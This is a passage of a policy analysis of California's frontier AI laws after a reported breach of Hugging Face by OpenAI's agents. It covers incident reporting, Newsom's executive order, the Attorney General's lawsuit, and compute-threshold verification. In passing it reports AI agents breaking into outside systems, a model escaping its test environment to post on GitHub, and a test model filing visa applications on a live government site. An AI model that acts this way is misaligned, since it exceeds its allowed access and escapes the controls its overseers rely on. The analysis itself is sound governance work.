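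However, an incident of either kind counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which included highly damaging cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed a danger without increasing it, and that a platform for sharing models is not critical infrastructure. This condition resembles the element of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy, although SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material. Wiener's claim is plausible, and OpenAI would have had fewer arguments against reporting under SB 1047, but the bill's text does not settle whether the claim is correct.

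The bill's other routes are less certain. To seek penalties, the Attorney General would first have had to show a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. Calvin argued that the bill would have given the state a start on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. He is right about the duties, but it is unclear whether a yearly audit would have caught this weakness by July of its first year.

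Even if either text had applied, OpenAI's report would have gone to the state in confidence, not to the public.

### How the public found out

The public has learned about such incidents from AI companies, the businesses their models broke into, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not announced. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. People outside the companies cannot tell how many other incidents there have been.

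OpenAI also allowed two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin thought they had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organization, which the terms left them little room to address. Their report is good evidence of what the models did but much weaker evidence of what the company knew and when.

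Arnold and Llerena also pointed out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It supported the law only after Newsom signed it.

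OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it would probably not have covered another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A definition based on one incident is likely to miss later incidents that take a different form. Monitoring and better security might prevent harm, but they would not by themselves give the public more information.

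Some critics questioned OpenAI's motives, including Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who suggested that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This may well be true, but it is not an argument against the amendment. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which presumably cost it more than a public statement would have.

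The objection about smaller rivals has more substance. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring technology could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made the same point against state regulation a year earlier, when it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often could not. The objection would be weaker if the Legislature limited the new duties to large frontier developers, because startups below the revenue threshold would be exempt. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

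Calvin found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers still saw it as a new idea that a model could be dangerous before release, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so.

### Who regretted the veto

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that more work remained. By September he said that events had proved SB 1047's critics wrong. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, also called Newsom's veto a mistake, arguing that governments plan for national security threats before an attack happens. In early September the two joined Daniel Didech, the Illinois legislator behind SB 315, in calling on the labs to negotiate a common pace of development and have third parties verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that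 they said this would not replace government action, but that they expected the technology to move faster than legislation.

Lofgren and Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level. He blamed the incident on reinforcement learning and wanted a federal institute to regulate the technique. Two years after the veto, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which she said the state had designed "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

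Newsom himself went considerably further that month. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, told the Government Operations Agency to recommend possible changes to state law by November 16. The agency had to consider:

- placing independent auditors inside large frontier developers' labs;
- independent checks of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
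- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outside experts would test regularly;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control and cover the recent cases.

The last item implies that the existing definition was too narrow, or at least too uncertain, because it would not otherwise have needed widening. The order could not change SB 53, which only the Legislature can amend. Kuang observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

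The order also set deadlines for carrying out two new laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Moses pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

The recommendations the state published on November 18 call for baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expanded incident reporting. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, so standards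 for all companies are consistent with that message. The shutdown power is harder to reconcile with it, because SB 1047 only required developers to be able to shut down models under their own control.

On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare to implement them. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will probably decide what happens to them. Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Wiener will be in Washington by then, because in November he won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi vacates in January (Torrez, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

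### The Attorney General and Washington

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can require OpenAI to produce internal records that it withheld from the outside researchers. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

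The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they hold up, the state will have obtained through litigation much of the information an incident report might have provided in July.

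The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws while asking companies for some of the information those laws require. Newsom's office warned in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025) that Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened to preempt California's laws, including those on frontier models. Moses wrote in November 2026 that a Justice Department task force was targeting the state's AI laws, but the federal government does not seem to have sued over SB 53 itself by early December.

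Congress could do more damage to SB 53 than a lawsuit by barring states from enforcing laws like it. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

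In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just reported that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force put a senior defense official in charge of designing a reporting process. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

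One federal lawsuit bears indirectly on SB 53. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over a separate California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, which xAI considers a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. The argument would matter more if California required companies to publish a technical figure such as training compute.

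## Whether outsiders can check which models pass the compute threshold

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether to change them. The department has to consider how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and its "external verifiability". According to the text in AGORA, the aim is a definition that is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The compute threshold is simple, and developers can apply it before training starts. But nobody else can apply it precisely while developers keep the amount of training compute private.

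The department can only advise, so moving the threshold takes another law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The Legislature replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026. The department told people not to send confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish their responses under their names. These terms are normal for a public consultation, but they meant a lab could hardly use the form to report how much compute its models had taken. SB 53 doesn't let the department demand the figures either. The state's register of reports, *Report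 Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and the department does not seem to have published a draft or the comments since.

### Estimating from outside

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, outsiders can get a good estimate of its training compute by assuming six operations per parameter per token. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024. The rule gives 3.8×10^25 operations, matching Meta's reported total. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which imply about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

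For most leading closed models, developers have not published these numbers, so estimators often start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company is known to have trained a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak for 20 days, the total is 5.2×10^25 operations. If they ran at 50 percent for 60 days, the total is 2.6×10^26. Both scenarios are plausible, but only the second exceeds the threshold. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips therefore still couldn't tell whether SB 53 covered the model.

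Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large public database of AI models, uses both methods. For some models, it instead infers compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch rates its estimates by confidence, and its documentation gives a 90 percent confidence range for each rating: within a factor of about 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. A "confident" estimate of 2×10^26 therefore has a range of about 7×10^25 to 6×10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold. Even a "confident" estimate has to reach about 3×10^26 before its whole range is above the threshold.

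In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably cross it soon. The number has presumably grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. As training runs grow, outsiders can be more confident that the largest models pass the threshold. The doubtful cases will more often involve newer or smaller developers approaching it for the first time, and the public knows less about those companies.

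Companies also disclose little about training compute voluntarily. In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which academic researchers score developers on how much they reveal, training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies.

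A company's conduct gives some indirect evidence of whether its models pass the threshold. Anthropic outlined a plan for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI said it had complied when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so both apparently consider themselves covered. But a compliance plan or a general assurance doesn't identify which models passed 10^26 operations. A system card isn't proof either, because labs published system cards before any law required them.

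### Which threshold Bauer-Kahan meant

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August 10 hearing on AI and cybersecurity that it was no secret that "no company had met the thresholds in the legislation" when SB 53 passed. She said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took "thresholds" to mean those for reporting an incident.

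The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), supports a different reading. Bauer-Kahan called this the "primary problem" before turning to the test of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which she called "secondary". Later she listed a "flat" threshold, almost certainly an automated transcription error for "FLOP", and a "spend" threshold, separately from casualties and damage. So she was talking mainly about who is covered. SB 53 has no spending test, and the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing correctly lists revenue and compute as the two tests for large developers. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $500 million well before the bill passed, so the test she thought nobody had met was presumably compute.

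The chair of the committee that oversees the law may have been wrong about 2025, since the Carnegie Endowment reported estimates that already put OpenAI and xAI over the threshold. But she had no official figure to check those estimates against. If she could not tell whether the law applied to anyone almost a year after it passed, ordinary readers of a transparency report have little chance of finding out.

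Her exchange with Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services didn't clear this up. She asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Snow talked about the summer's incidents but did not say whether any company had filed the confidential summaries that large developers must file with the state. A filing would have shown that at least one company considered itself covered. In *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Leathley (2026) reported that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of new bills at a second hearing, held on October 27 to discuss SB 53's results.

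### The case for publishing the figure

The most practical reason to publish training compute is enforcement. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had published one. A developer that publishes nothing is breaking the law if its model is above the threshold, but outsiders can't tell it apart from a developer whose model is below the threshold. The Attorney General could investigate, but he would first need a reason to suspect that company.

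Published figures would also improve research on how compute relates to ability. Some existing compute estimates were derived from benchmark scores, so using them to test whether compute predicts those scores would be circular. The Department of Technology also lacks compute figures for the leading models, yet it must advise whether 10^26 still describes the frontier.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is the standard defense of using training compute to decide which models a law covers. It argues that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. Their verification argument assumes that someone has access to the relevant records, from the developer or from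 the company that rented out the chips. California adopted a compute threshold without arranging for that access, so it lost one of the advantages the paper claims for such thresholds.

### The case against

A published compute figure can help competitors infer how a lab trained its model. Suppose a lab publishes a total of 3×10^26 operations, and a competitor guesses from the model's speed and price that it has about 500 billion active parameters. If nearly all the compute went into initial training, the competitor can use the rule of thumb to estimate that the lab trained on 100 trillion tokens of text. The competitor can also compare the total with the model's performance to judge how efficient the lab's methods are. A breakdown into initial training and reinforcement learning would reveal more about the lab's strategy.

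This is a reasonable objection to publishing exact figures, but it is much weaker against publishing a range, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27", and weaker still against stating only that the model is above the threshold. That statement would settle who is covered, though researchers would learn little from it.

Another objection is that the compute figure is a less reliable sign of risk than it used to be. Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She considered the thresholds then in use shortsighted and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk.

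Later developments have mostly strengthened her case. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought better returns. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) pointed out that developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, and that rapid growth in this practice could undermine rules based on training compute. SB 53 does not count this compute, and it can miss distilled models.

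The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold even though federal testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said that one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model. She also described attackers who split an operation into small steps, give the simple ones to weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download, and finish with a frontier model. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the same hearing that attackers could do a lot of damage with models well behind the best.

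There is good evidence that a compute threshold misses dangerous models, but that does not justify keeping training compute figures secret. If compute has become a poor guide to risk, publishing the figures is the easiest way to show it, and would give California's Legislature better grounds for choosing another test. Developers would need a common counting rule, however, because SB 53 does not say whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Without such a rule, two honest developers could report quite different totals for similar work.

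The labs have said very little about whether they should have to publish training compute. Guru asked whether lawmakers should lower the training threshold, but she didn't say whether companies should disclose where their models stood, and she stressed that she worked on the technical side and was not fully informed about Anthropic's policy work. OpenAI's John Lindsay listed rules his company supports, including published safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, but he did not list disclosure of training compute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Wiener do not appear to have taken a public position on adding the figure to SB 53's disclosures. Meta published a total in its report on Llama 3.1, but that does not show it would accept a legal duty to do so.

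### Telling only the state

Developers could instead file the figure confidentially with the state. The European Union's AI Act already has a similar requirement. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and must keep a record of the training compute that regulators can request. The Commission is to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk. It can also classify models below the threshold this way, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

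California could copy the main parts of this. The Office of Emergency Services already has a channel for confidential filings, and the state could publish the names of the covered models without their compute figures. The Legislature would need to extend the law's public records exemption to those figures.

Someone would also have to check the compute total that the developer reports. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, which could help from 2029. The law will then bar unregistered people from conducting certain audits of compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor could compare the reported total with the developer's training logs and chip records, which outside estimators never see.

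A confidential filing arguably meets the review's standard, because the state is a party other than the developer. Researchers would still have to rely on estimates, and the public would have to trust the state's list. Even so, a confidential filing seems the better option for now. It would establish which developers are covered, give the Department of Technology actual compute figures, and reveal little that a competitor could use. The department could later publish industry-wide totals, or release individual figures once they had lost their commercial value.

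### Drawing the line somewhere else

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the law for years. The eleven included Cuéllar, of the governor's 2025 working group, who has since moved to Anthropic.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that lawmakers regulate companies rather than models. The law could apply to companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a set threshold. They argued that many of the risks come from how a developer operates as a whole, including what it does with models it never releases. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument, because it involved an internal prototype. Under a company-level rule,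 nobody would need to know that prototype's training compute to decide whether the law applied.

A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would instead cover a company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, provided it had put at least $5 million into one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is not necessarily easier to check than compute, though. Publicly traded companies publish audited accounts, but these rarely separate AI from other research, and private companies need not publish accounts. The Reason Foundation also warned that compliance would become harder if every state wrote its own definition, and recommended that states follow common national and international standards. SB 53 moves toward this by requiring its review to take similar federal and international thresholds into account.

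A threshold could also rise with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would take in about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. But a developer could not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on the size of a competitor's run, which the competitor may not have disclosed. Disclosure would therefore matter even more under such a rule than it does under the present one.

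OpenAI would rather base the rules on what models can do than on compute. In September 2026 it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Capabilities are closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but a developer can't be certain of them until it has trained the model, and outsiders need access to the model to measure them.

In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a more specific yardstick, perplexity, as part of a proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

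perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better predictors score lower. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that. It also has to test every model on the same passages, which no developer should have trained on. An independent tester with access to the model's probabilities could run the test without learning how much compute the developer had used.

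Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's results and offered to work with other labs, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A perplexity threshold would therefore share a weakness with the compute threshold, and might be worse on this point because SB 53 at least counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.
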